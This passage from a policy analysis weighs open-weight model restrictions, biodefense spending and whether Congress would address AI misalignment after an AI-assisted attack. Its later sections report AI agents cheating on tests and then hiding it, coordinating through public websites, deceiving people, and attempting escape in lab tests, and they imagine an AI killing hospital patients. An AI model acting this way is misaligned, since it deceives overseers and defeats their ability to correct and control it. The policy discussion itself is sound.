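Supporters of restriction can also answer the objection that Chinese models are only a few months behind. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging the risk of Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. A model good enough to help make a pathogen does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. Published models remain available permanently, so preventing some releases could reduce the number of dangerous models, even if not to zero.

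Keeping the most advanced models closed was also one of the two safeguards that lowered experts' risk estimates in the 2025 survey. And a country that publishes such models itself would have a weak case for asking China to stop.

### The case for openness

A hospital or vaccine laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers cannot suddenly lose it the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable, and does not have to send confidential data to an outside company. Researchers can also inspect an open model and retrain it for a narrow task. Hosted models with strict biological filters may refuse harmless questions about the diseases that biodefense researchers study.

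Rules against biological weapons can hinder the people working to prevent them. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that existing export regulations may be increasing the risk they were meant to reduce. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

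Openness also limits how much power a few organizations have. If everyone had to use hosted models, a handful of companies, and officials with influence over them, could decide who gets the most capable AI and what they may ask it. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks open models discourage investment so much that the state may end up providing AI itself. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value.

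Most governments, universities and small companies cannot afford to train a leading model. If American developers stopped publishing model weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models, as Just Security warns, and the United States would have less influence over their safeguards.

A restriction on publishing weights would face a serious free-speech objection but would probably survive it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a 1990s case in which an academic challenged a license requirement for publishing his encryption software. An appeals court treated source code, which people write and read, as protected speech, but did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code, because people don't discuss ideas by reading billions of numbers. An opponent could reply that AI researchers publish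 weights to share and check their results. The decision is not binding, and higher courts have not settled the question.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases if Congress clearly authorizes it and developers can challenge a refusal. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI, so a lawyer opposed to licensing might be less confident that courts would allow it. A hurried order based on an old export law would be easier to defeat in court than a statute that gives developers a proper appeal.

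The argument for openness is strongest for models that people already have, since a restriction would burden honest users and leave attackers with their copies. It is weakest for a new model that tests show would substantially help someone make a contagious pathogen. In that case, the developer could give vetted laboratories most of the defensive benefit without publishing the weights. Most models fall between these two, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* sensibly opposes both banning them and exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

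### An attack with an open model

An attacker who ran an open model at home would leave no chat logs with a provider. Without the attacker's computer, investigators might never learn that the attack involved AI. They would therefore be more likely to recognize an attack as AI-assisted if the attacker used a hosted model. This could direct the political response toward hosted models even if attackers used both kinds equally often.

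If investigators did identify an open model, its country of origin would matter a great deal. After an attack with a Chinese model, Congress would have the House recommendations ready and a foreign company to blame. A recent crime suggests those recommendations would do little to prevent another attack. In late September and early October, someone breached several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the breach as a warning, but removing Chinese models from American government offices would not have prevented it and would not prevent a biological attack.

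An attack that used an American open model would be more awkward for an administration that had promoted such models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that open models had a "tremendous role" to play and that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Security agencies care less about keeping models open. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can easily imagine an order like the one against Fable covering open models that Americans develop, or even those that run on American servers. Companies planning to publish a similar model would probably postpone the release without waiting for an order.

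### An attack with a hosted model

Officials would first turn to the company that provided the model, which could close accounts or withdraw the product. They would have no immediate reason to restrict open weights, but a developer facing criticism might give them one by showing that an open model gave the same biological advice. Anthropic had defended Fable in a similar way, by pointing to other models. Officials could respond by treating the developer more leniently or by restricting open models as well.

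Restrictions on hosted models would also make open-weight ones more attractive to the next attacker. If providers began checking the identity of anyone who asked about dangerous biology, a person planning harm could avoid the check by downloading a model. Legislators might not deal with this until a second attack, because few would want to create more opposition to the original bill by regulating open-weight models too.

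The government would probably place new restrictions on open-weight models after a deadly attack that used one. If the attacker used a hosted model instead, it might only order a review of open-weight models. In either case, the most likely new measure is federal testing of American open models. A law against publishing the most capable models is much less likely, and would probably pass only after an attack that killed people and strong evidence that an open model had made a difference.

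The new Congress may be more willing to pass such a law than the old one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-sponsor. But President Trump could veto a publication ban. Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need dozens of Republican votes in the House and about eleven in the Senate to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him.

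## Where would new biodefense money go?

Few legislators would want to vote against biodefense money after an attack, though a ban on publishing AI models would divide Congress. Congress could probably provide the money as quickly as it did after the anthrax letters, because the offices it created or expanded in those years still exist and already have lists of what they want to buy. It would have to choose between buying more drugs and vaccines for known agents and funding defenses that work against many agents, including new ones.

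### The budget in 2026

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS, runs BARDA, Project BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile. The table's figures for fiscal 2025 and 2026 come from ASPR's operating plan (2026), and those for fiscal 2027 come from its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| Budget line ($ millions) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
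| BARDA (late-stage development) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield (purchases) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 315 | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 240 | 240 | 0 |

The proposed budget would cut BARDA by about 28%. The cut looks larger because about $105 million would move to a new line for staff costs. The hospital grants would end. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that related work would shift to the CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness program, which gives grants to the state and local health departments that hand out stockpiled drugs in an emergency.

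ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a five-year plan published in July, puts HHS spending on medical countermeasures at $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025. NIH research accounted for $2.9 billion of that, including about $470 million for vaccines, half of it for influenza. According to the plan, the NIH figures are too high because they rely on an older way of classifying research. NIAID has since stopped treating biodefense and pandemic preparedness as one of its three main research areas.

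### Cuts since 2025

For fiscal 2026, President Trump proposed cutting the NIH budget from $46.8 billion to $27.9 billion and the CDC's from $9.2 billion to $4.3 billion, according to a table by ASPPH, an association of public health schools. Congress kept both close to their previous levels. As of 24 November, a temporary law was holding most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, and the Senate had passed none of the regular spending bills for 2027, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

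Budget totals can hide cuts to individual programs. Leader's Edge (2025), a trade magazine, reported that the administration began cutting or eliminating many biodefense programs in early 2025. That August, HHS announced it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These projects were among the country's more flexible defenses, because manufacturers can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus by changing its genetic instructions while keeping most of the production process. An attack with an unfamiliar virus would put the administration under pressure to revive them.

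Much of this system rests on the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), which created BARDA. Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019, but its core authorities expired in 2023. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) explains that Congress has kept many of the programs going through temporary spending laws. A December 2024 spending package included a renewal, but Congress removed it after members of Trump's transition team objected to the package's size.

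On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill (Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). They will probably have to reintroduce it in January. It would be an obvious bill to pass after an attack because it already has sponsors in both parties and deals with hospitals, countermeasures and the stockpile.

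### Known agents or any agent

The first option is to buy countermeasures for particular agents, as the government did after 2001. An anthrax vaccine or botulism antitoxin has a clear purpose, and officials can work out how many doses they need. But either may be useless against other agents.

The second is to pay for defenses that do not depend on knowing the agent in advance:

- **Early detection by sequencing.** Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and look for anything unusual. An ordinary test finds only the agents it was designed to find.
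- **Indoor air protection.** Filters, better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce the amount of an airborne pathogen that people breathe in.
- **Protective equipment.** A well-fitted respirator filters out airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the pathogen.
- **Adaptable vaccines and drugs.** Developers prepare and test a production method before an outbreak, then adjust it to the new agent. Some drugs may also work against a whole family of viruses.

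The government already funds both defenses against specific known agents and defenses that work more broadly. ASPR's plan shows that in fiscal 2025, BARDA had about $516 million for anthrax, smallpox, botulism, and Ebola and its relatives. It had about $162 million for products and rapid-response systems not tied to one agent, and another $297 million for drugs that work against many microbes, especially drug-resistant ones. NIH research favors broader work, with about $4 million for anthrax and roughly $590 million for work on multiple threats. The preference for known agents is therefore strongest among the programs that turn research into products and buy them.

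AI-designed agents would strengthen the case for broad defenses. A vaccine prepares the immune system to recognize particular features of a pathogen, and a designed pathogen might lack them. The government also cannot stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. A sequencing laboratory might still detect an unfamiliar virus, and a respirator would filter it out.

But known agents will probably remain the greater danger for some time. Most people in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at tasks that have established methods, and designing a new pathogen that works is much harder than copying an old one. Some broad defenses are also far from ready. ASPR says too few broad-spectrum antivirals are in development, so a sudden increase in funding could not buy many of them within a year or two.

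Spending on sequencing or respirators would not help much against the most likely first attack, one using a purified toxin. Sequencing detects genetic material, and a purified toxin contains little or none. A respirator could keep out an airborne toxin but would not protect against poison in food.

### Why a crisis favors known agents

Money moves fastest through programs that already have contracts, such as BioShield. BioShield can pay only for countermeasures against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified. The July plan names ten biological threats on that list, including anthrax, smallpox and plague, but not ricin. After a ricin attack, the department could add it, and HHS could then buy a treatment, even though ricin rarely harms anyone. BioShield also cannot use the government's more flexible type of contract, which might suit a new vaccine platform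 better than an ordinary purchase.

Suppliers have reason to defend the existing programs. The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition that includes makers of countermeasures, recommends $4.4 billion for BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile in fiscal 2027, about 37% more than they received in 2026. Its members would benefit, but the request may still be sound, because a factory that closes for lack of government orders may take years to replace. Indoor air protection has no comparable federal customer. Thousands of private owners would have to improve their buildings, and no spending line in ASPR's plan covers that work.

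Officials also want to show that they have responded to the recent attack. This favors vaccines over better ventilation, because officials can announce a number of doses and photograph them arriving, but nobody can see an outbreak that ventilation prevented. The VaxGen contract showed how the desire for a visible response can lead the government to order a product long before it is ready.

Officials will be tempted to spend new money on replacing products the government has already bought. When BioShield stops funding a product, the stockpile takes over the cost of replacing expired doses. ASPR expects replacements for products first bought through BioShield to cost $947 million in fiscal 2029, up from $126 million in 2025. The 2029 cost is almost as much as the stockpile's entire current budget. If Congress doesn't provide the money, manufacturers may stop making some of the products, and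 the government would lose what it spent developing them.

The tendency to fund defenses against known agents may be weaker now than in 2001, because the agencies' plans have changed. The July plan lists needs of $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029, about 65% of it for emerging diseases and products that work against multiple threats. BARDA wants its main budget line for products not tied to one agent to grow from $87 million in 2025 to $4.9 billion in 2027. Congress would already have this proposal to use after an attack.

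Congress would probably fund only part of the federal health agencies' plan. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the plan does not set clear priorities (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). If Congress provided half the money and let the agencies choose how to spend it, existing contracts would be the easiest to fund first.

### What the Belfer Center recommends

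*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), an August report from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes the most detailed recent case for broad defenses. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The report argues that strong defenses could discourage attackers by making them doubt that an attack would succeed or spread. This argument is more convincing for a government weighing the consequences of an attack than for a lone attacker who wants attention. Still, the same defenses would reduce the harm from any attack they failed to deter.

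Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national monitoring system that tests wastewater and uses sequencing to find known and new pathogens. Federal law would set how much of the country the system must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. Long-term contracts with sequencing companies and laboratories would keep it running between emergencies.

One proposal would pay for early warning through a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, with money set aside for several years, matching grants for states, and extra funding that starts automatically in an emergency. The fund would address what Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, calls "boom and bust" funding, according to Murphy. Congress might still divert the money, as it did with part of BioShield's ten-year fund.

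The July plan gives some idea of what better detection would cost. The CDC programs it covers, which include diagnostic testing, sequencing and wastewater monitoring, had $440 million in fiscal 2025 and are seeking $742 million for 2027. That $302 million increase is small beside the $11.6 billion increase BARDA is seeking over the same two years. A fairly modest emergency bill could therefore fund much of what detection needs, if someone in Congress made detection a priority.

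### AI-specific spending

An attack involving a chatbot would create demand for spending on AI. Government testing of models would probably come first, because it is cheap and obviously connected to the attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want developers to test advanced models for biological risks before release, under standards from a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft Great American AI Act proposed a yearly sum for the center that is only about a tenth of BARDA's 2026 budget. Most of the useful tests would still need biologists and laboratory time, which cost more than written questions.

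AI-assisted surveillance and drug design could attract more money. Software can help find an unusual genetic sequence among millions, and biological AI tools can suggest proteins to try as drugs. BARDA already plans to invest in AI-based diagnostics and in ways to speed up countermeasure development. A promising design still has to pass laboratory tests, human trials and manufacturing checks, so AI may shorten the early stages without making a drug available soon after an attack. Agencies would also have an incentive to justify projects they already wanted by calling them responses to AI.

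The third candidate is microbial forensics, which uses genetic and other evidence to work out where a pathogen came from and whether somebody engineered it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose turning FELIX, an intelligence-community research program on detecting engineered organisms, into a permanent service. The anthrax investigation showed the value and limits of such evidence. Even perfect forensics on a pathogen could not show whether a chatbot had advised the person who made it.

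### An illustration using the old growth rates

The table applies the growth in civilian biodefense spending between fiscal 2001 and 2005, excluding BioShield, to the $6.7 billion that HHS had for countermeasures in 2025. One column multiplies the 2025 budget by the same growth factors, and the other adds the same number of dollars. The table illustrates the old pattern and is not a forecast.

| Fiscal year after the attack | Same growth rate ($ billions) | Same added dollars ($ billions) |
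|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| First | 44.3 | 10.0 |
| Second | 51.4 | 10.7 |
| Third | 57.3 | 11.2 |
| Fourth | 64.5 | 11.8 |

The two starting budgets differ slightly in what they cover. The 2025 figure includes BioShield and a lot of work on influenza and drug-resistant infections, but not the main grants to hospitals and health departments.

The first column is not believable. Spending multiplied in 2002 largely because it had been so low before. The same growth rate now would give the agencies more than twice the roughly $20.3 billion they ask for in fiscal 2027, and their plan already ignores competing priorities. The second column is more realistic but ignores inflation. In today's money, the first-year increase after 2001 would be about $6 billion, which would bring the total to nearly $13 billion. Even that total assumes the attack would frighten the country as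 much as the letters did.

If the old pattern held, the total would not fall much afterwards. In the second column, it would stay between $11.5 billion and $12.2 billion for the next eight years. But prices rose by about a fifth between 2005 and 2013, so a flat budget bought about a sixth less by 2013. Funding for some programs also fell even before inflation. If new grants to states and cities started at $1 billion and followed the path of those after 2001, they would fall to about $700 million by the twelfth year.

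### Does biodefense displace ordinary public health?

Skeptics argue that preparing for rare attacks takes money from work on diseases that kill people every year. Influenza, for example, kills thousands of Americans even in a mild season. Microbiologists who wrote to NIH in 2005 made a similar complaint. A health department can also lose experienced staff to a new biodefense program, then lose the program when the grant ends.

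The way Congress writes budgets gives this argument some support. The same bill funds ASPR, the CDC, medical research and education. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* puts the bill's regular discretionary funding for 2027 at $209.9 billion. Any increase for biodefense within that limit has to come from something else. The 2027 request also suggests that the hospital grants, which pay for preparation that could help in any disaster, are easier to cut than BioShield. It would abolish the grants but reduce BioShield by 15%.

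Supporters of biodefense can reply that Congress usually pays for a major emergency with money outside the regular spending limit, so the initial spending need not displace other programs. They can also point to everyday benefits. In 2024, a CDC laboratory identified a rare anthrax-like infection in a Louisiana welder within hours instead of days, and the patient received an antibody treatment from the stockpile. People at risk of mpox, a disease related to smallpox, have received smallpox vaccine from the government's supply.

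These examples show that even countermeasures for known agents can have other uses, but most doses in the stockpile will expire without anyone needing them. The skeptics' argument is much weaker against broad defenses such as wastewater monitoring and public health laboratories, which are useful every winter. The argument is strongest if the emergency money runs out and the government keeps buying drugs by cutting funding for the health departments that would have to get them to patients after the next attack.

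## Would the response target misuse and ignore misalignment?

Vaccines, DNA screening and identity checks would make it harder for a person to kill people with an AI system's help. They would do very little about misalignment, in which the AI system has aims that nobody intended. Some people who worry about misalignment have hoped that an early disaster would win governments over to their view. Others expect a biological attack to convince Washington that the danger lies in bad users instead. The first measures after an attack would probably deal mainly with misuse. But Congress was already discussing misaligned AI by the autumn of 2026, and some of the bills before it cover both dangers.

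### The argument that it would

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats loss of control over powerful AI systems and misuse by malicious people as separate routes to catastrophe. Developers can address misuse by refusing malicious users' requests, checking who is asking and giving defenders better tools, all while they build more powerful systems. But checking users does not help if the danger is that a powerful enough system will escape control, and in that case building a more powerful system may be the worst thing to do.

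*Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. In the supplement, they imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might then claim that the real risk had always been AI in the wrong hands, and ask for the freedom to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had jailbroken a model, the companies might add that the model had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one. Either response would speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

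Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the claim that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt to destroy humanity before a successful one. They therefore think any AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and that the public would learn lessons about weak systems from it. They also expect people to get used to alarming behavior as AI systems gradually become more competent at it. Models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and most people were unconcerned, partly because the tests were contrived and the attempts were rare.

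They also don't expect companies to learn much from a disaster. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, because its engineers understood every component. AI developers cannot yet trace unwanted behavior to its cause, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. Similarly, after a biological attack, they would add a filter for the kind of question the attacker had asked. That might well stop the next attacker, but nobody would learn from it what the model might do without being asked.

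Two episodes from 2026 fit the argument. Anthropic added a filter after Fable raised alarm about misuse, and OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face breach, in which agents misbehaved without being asked to. Each company responded to the apparent cause, as Congress did after the anthrax letters when it wrote laboratory rules with foreign terrorists and criminals in mind.

### Why an attack might not work as a warning

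*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) gave a more general reason for pessimism. Soares, who posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res, had advised people in early 2021 to treat COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. If they could get governments to ban the riskiest pathogen research after a pandemic had killed millions, they might later manage something similar for AI. By October 2022 he judged that they had achieved almost nothing, although the ban should have been easier. Only a few researchers wanted to do such experiments, often with public money, whereas a huge industry wants to build AI, and the reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI are more abstract. He argued that anyone who counts on a warning shot has to explain why sensible advisers would have more influence next time.

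President Trump's order of May 2025 weakens this argument a little, because it restricted federal funding for much of the research Soares had in mind. But it came more than five years after the pandemic began. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a response that slow might come too late to affect the models that prompted it.

Advocates of an immediate halt to more powerful AI have listed the criteria a warning shot would have to meet to cause a halt. The table compares their reasoning about pandemics with the same criteria applied to a small toxin attack, which is more likely to happen first. The judgments about the toxin attack are inferences.

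| Criterion | A pandemic made with AI help | A small toxin attack with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible, because safeguards are imperfect and open models keep improving | More likely |
| Early enough to act on | Doubtful, since it could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Probably only if people died |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Partly, after years of warnings about chatbots |
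| People attribute it to AI | Doubtful, since even the pathogen's origin may stay unknown | Easier, if police find chat logs |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful, since AI would help to fight the pandemic | Doubtful, since people could blame the poisoner or one company |

A pandemic would be the hardest kind of attack to trace to AI and the least likely to cause a backlash against it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. To link a pandemic to a chatbot, investigators would also need records of the relevant conversations, which the provider might have deleted or prefer not to reveal. Even if investigators proved the link, the public might want more AI, because a pandemic would create an urgent need for new drugs and companies have promised for years that AI will speed up medicine.

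Chat logs would make a toxin attack easier to attribute to AI, but they would also show a person asking for help with a crime. Clearer evidence that AI mattered would therefore make the misuse explanation more convincing, so better forensics alone would be unlikely to lead people to treat an attack as a warning about misalignment.

An eighth criterion is whether a well-formed response is ready and has influential backers. Misuse clearly meets this criterion because the DNA screening bill, S. 3741, already has broad support. Misalignment mostly did not meet it when Soares wrote, but that has since changed.

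People also have to understand what they are seeing. Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event works as a warning only if people know beforehand what it would mean, recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. In their hypothetical example, an AI system running intensive-care machines decides that some patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some commentators are debating whether the patients should have been on life support at all. If people could be this confused when misaligned AI kills directly, hardly anyone would think of misalignment after an attack by a human unless it had been explained to them beforehand.

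### Have governments done better elsewhere?

Critics of Soares replied that one failure proves little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, noted that governments can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one, although he gave a sane response to AI only about a 10% chance. Others cited the strong reaction to September 11, the Y2K computer repairs, and the American program to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A commenter called Mau thought slowing nuclear proliferation had been harder than banning risky pathogen research would be, because countries had much stronger reasons to want a bomb.

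Some of these examples are less encouraging than they look. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern warfare, and industry had good substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Many companies and governments, however, want more capable AI. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent because states wanted them. But the United States and the Soviet Union mostly restrained other countries while keeping their own arsenals, whereas a halt to frontier AI would require the leading countries to restrain themselves.

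The commenter LawrenceC was more hopeful, because governments are good at things they already know how to do. His examples included sanctions, breaking up large companies and spending heavily on computing power to get ahead. This fits what happened after the anthrax letters, when Congress expanded existing programs first. But spending on computing power is also a concern, because it would bring more capable systems sooner. Someone replied by asking whether it would really help if the United States beat China to building the dangerous system.

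Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and a commenter called evhub, never expected much from governments and hoped instead that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give this view some support, but those pauses followed misbehavior by OpenAI's own agents. The alarm over Fable suggests that a company whose model had helped a poisoner would improve its filters and otherwise continue as before.

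Someone can expect warning shots and still have little faith in the response. In 2022, the forecaster elifland made quick guesses of a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then turn a disastrous future into a good one. Multiplied together, these give about 0.7%, which he considered high for a single way of reducing the risk. If the breach of Hugging Face counts as a warning shot, the first figure becomes 100%, but the total rises only to about 0.9%.

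### Would politicians act to save themselves?

In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, the AI researcher Krueger argues that politicians do not need a disaster to make them act on AI. He thinks people have been comparing AI with the wrong problems. Most disasters do not threaten politicians, so they can wait until the public forces them to act. A misaligned AI system could kill everyone, including politicians. Once they realize this, Krueger expects them to treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. His best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

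The anthrax letters support part of this theory. Senators were among the targets, and Congress moved unusually quickly, but it acted against the people it thought might send such letters. An attacker who used a chatbot to poison members of Congress would make lawmakers afraid of similar attackers, and perhaps of chatbots that help such attackers, but not obviously of an AI system acting alone.

Krueger's theory also requires politicians to believe a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, and abstract arguments rarely make people very afraid. Fear does not guarantee agreement either. Krueger himself notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament after the Second World War but could not agree on the details.

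### What Congress had already heard

Soares wrote in 2022, and the book's supplement dates from August 2025, so neither accounts for the Hugging Face breach. Even without a biological attack, the breach made senators think about AI systems that act on their own.

Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported that Senator Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting the agents' misbehavior. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, separately asked the company about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate. On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI". METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

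Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the senators that some models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots." Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason partly in that way the year before.

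This evidence counts against the claim that a visible warning about misalignment will never come. It is also evidence against the timing argument, because a fairly weak AI system misbehaved in public without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the breach is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, and that the political reaction so far has been weak, as they predicted.

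The record partly supports that reply. At the hearing, Senators Joni Ernst and Gary Peters worried that China would gain if the United States slowed down, while Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. By early December there was still no clear consensus on the core of a bill, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, although a September poll had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

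Even so, legislators now have proposals about misalignment. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The sponsors attached a finished proposal to the event, as Kingdon's model would predict.

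The bill would be poorly suited to a poisoning. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A chatbot that answers a poisoner's questions is not out of control, and lawyers could argue about whether its help was unintended. The bill may not cover the kind of breach its sponsors cite, either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in an internal test that used an unreleased model.

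The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

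Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one way a misuse disaster could lead to limits on superintelligence. They point to officials who already wanted to invade Iraq and used September 11 to push for it. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use an AI-assisted attack in the same way, but only if they were in office and ready. This was mostly hypothetical when the supplement appeared in 2025, but a few members of Congress now have a bill. They would still need a veto-proof majority or a president who agreed with them, whereas in 2002 the president already wanted the war.

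An attack could also push misalignment down the agenda. The next Congress will already have to deal with data centers, jobs and civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's list of AI priorities. If people had just died from a poison, the committees that handle AI would probably address that first, and they could easily postpone a hearing on deceptive models.

### What each measure would do

A law's effect on misalignment depends more on its content than on why Congress passed it. Some measures that legislators might adopt against poisoners would also help with misaligned systems. The table covers the main candidates. A measure counts as useful against misalignment if it would make misaligned behavior less likely, easier to detect or less harmful.

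| Measure | What it would reduce | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Misuse, and a little of the harm from misalignment | It stops dangerous orders whoever places them, but it does not change an AI system's aims and blocks only one route to harm |
| User checks | Misuse | They keep dangerous help from strangers, but a misaligned system needs no malicious user |
| Refusal training | Misuse | It teaches a model to turn down requests, and says little about what the model does unasked |
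| Pre-release testing | Both, if the tests cover both | Tests of biological knowledge find one danger, and tests for deception or evading control find the other |
| Incident reporting | Both, indirectly | Officials and other developers can learn from failures, provided the law defines incidents broadly |
| Security of weights | Both | It makes a model harder for thieves to steal and harder for the model to copy elsewhere |
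| Licensing | Both, depending on the conditions | A regulator could demand protection against misuse alone, or evidence that the developer can control the system |
| Limits on training | Both, but mainly misalignment | They delay more capable systems, while existing models stay available to attackers |

The table so far supports the pessimists' view that the response would target misuse and ignore misalignment. The measures that would probably come first, such as screening and user checks, do the least about misalignment. Limits on training, which would do the most, are the least likely to pass.

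Testing and incident reporting are less discouraging, because they are fairly likely to pass and could cover both dangers. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would cover both. According to *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk begins with help in making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but companies would also have to report loss of control and deception by a model. Legislators who voted for the bill because of a poisoning would also be voting for its misalignment provisions, even if they had not thought about them.

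Companies might not resist the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules much. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. If legislators dropped the more disputed parts of the Act to pass something quickly, the reporting rules could well survive.

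The details could still undo much of the benefit. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, deception counts as a reportable incident only outside a designed evaluation, which spares companies from reporting every test that works as intended. But developers have seen much of the deception so far in tests. The timing of tests matters too. OpenAI had not released the model that its agents used against Hugging Face, so a check just before release would have come too late. Liu reports that Hobbhahn wants independent evaluation throughout development, along with monitoring during training.

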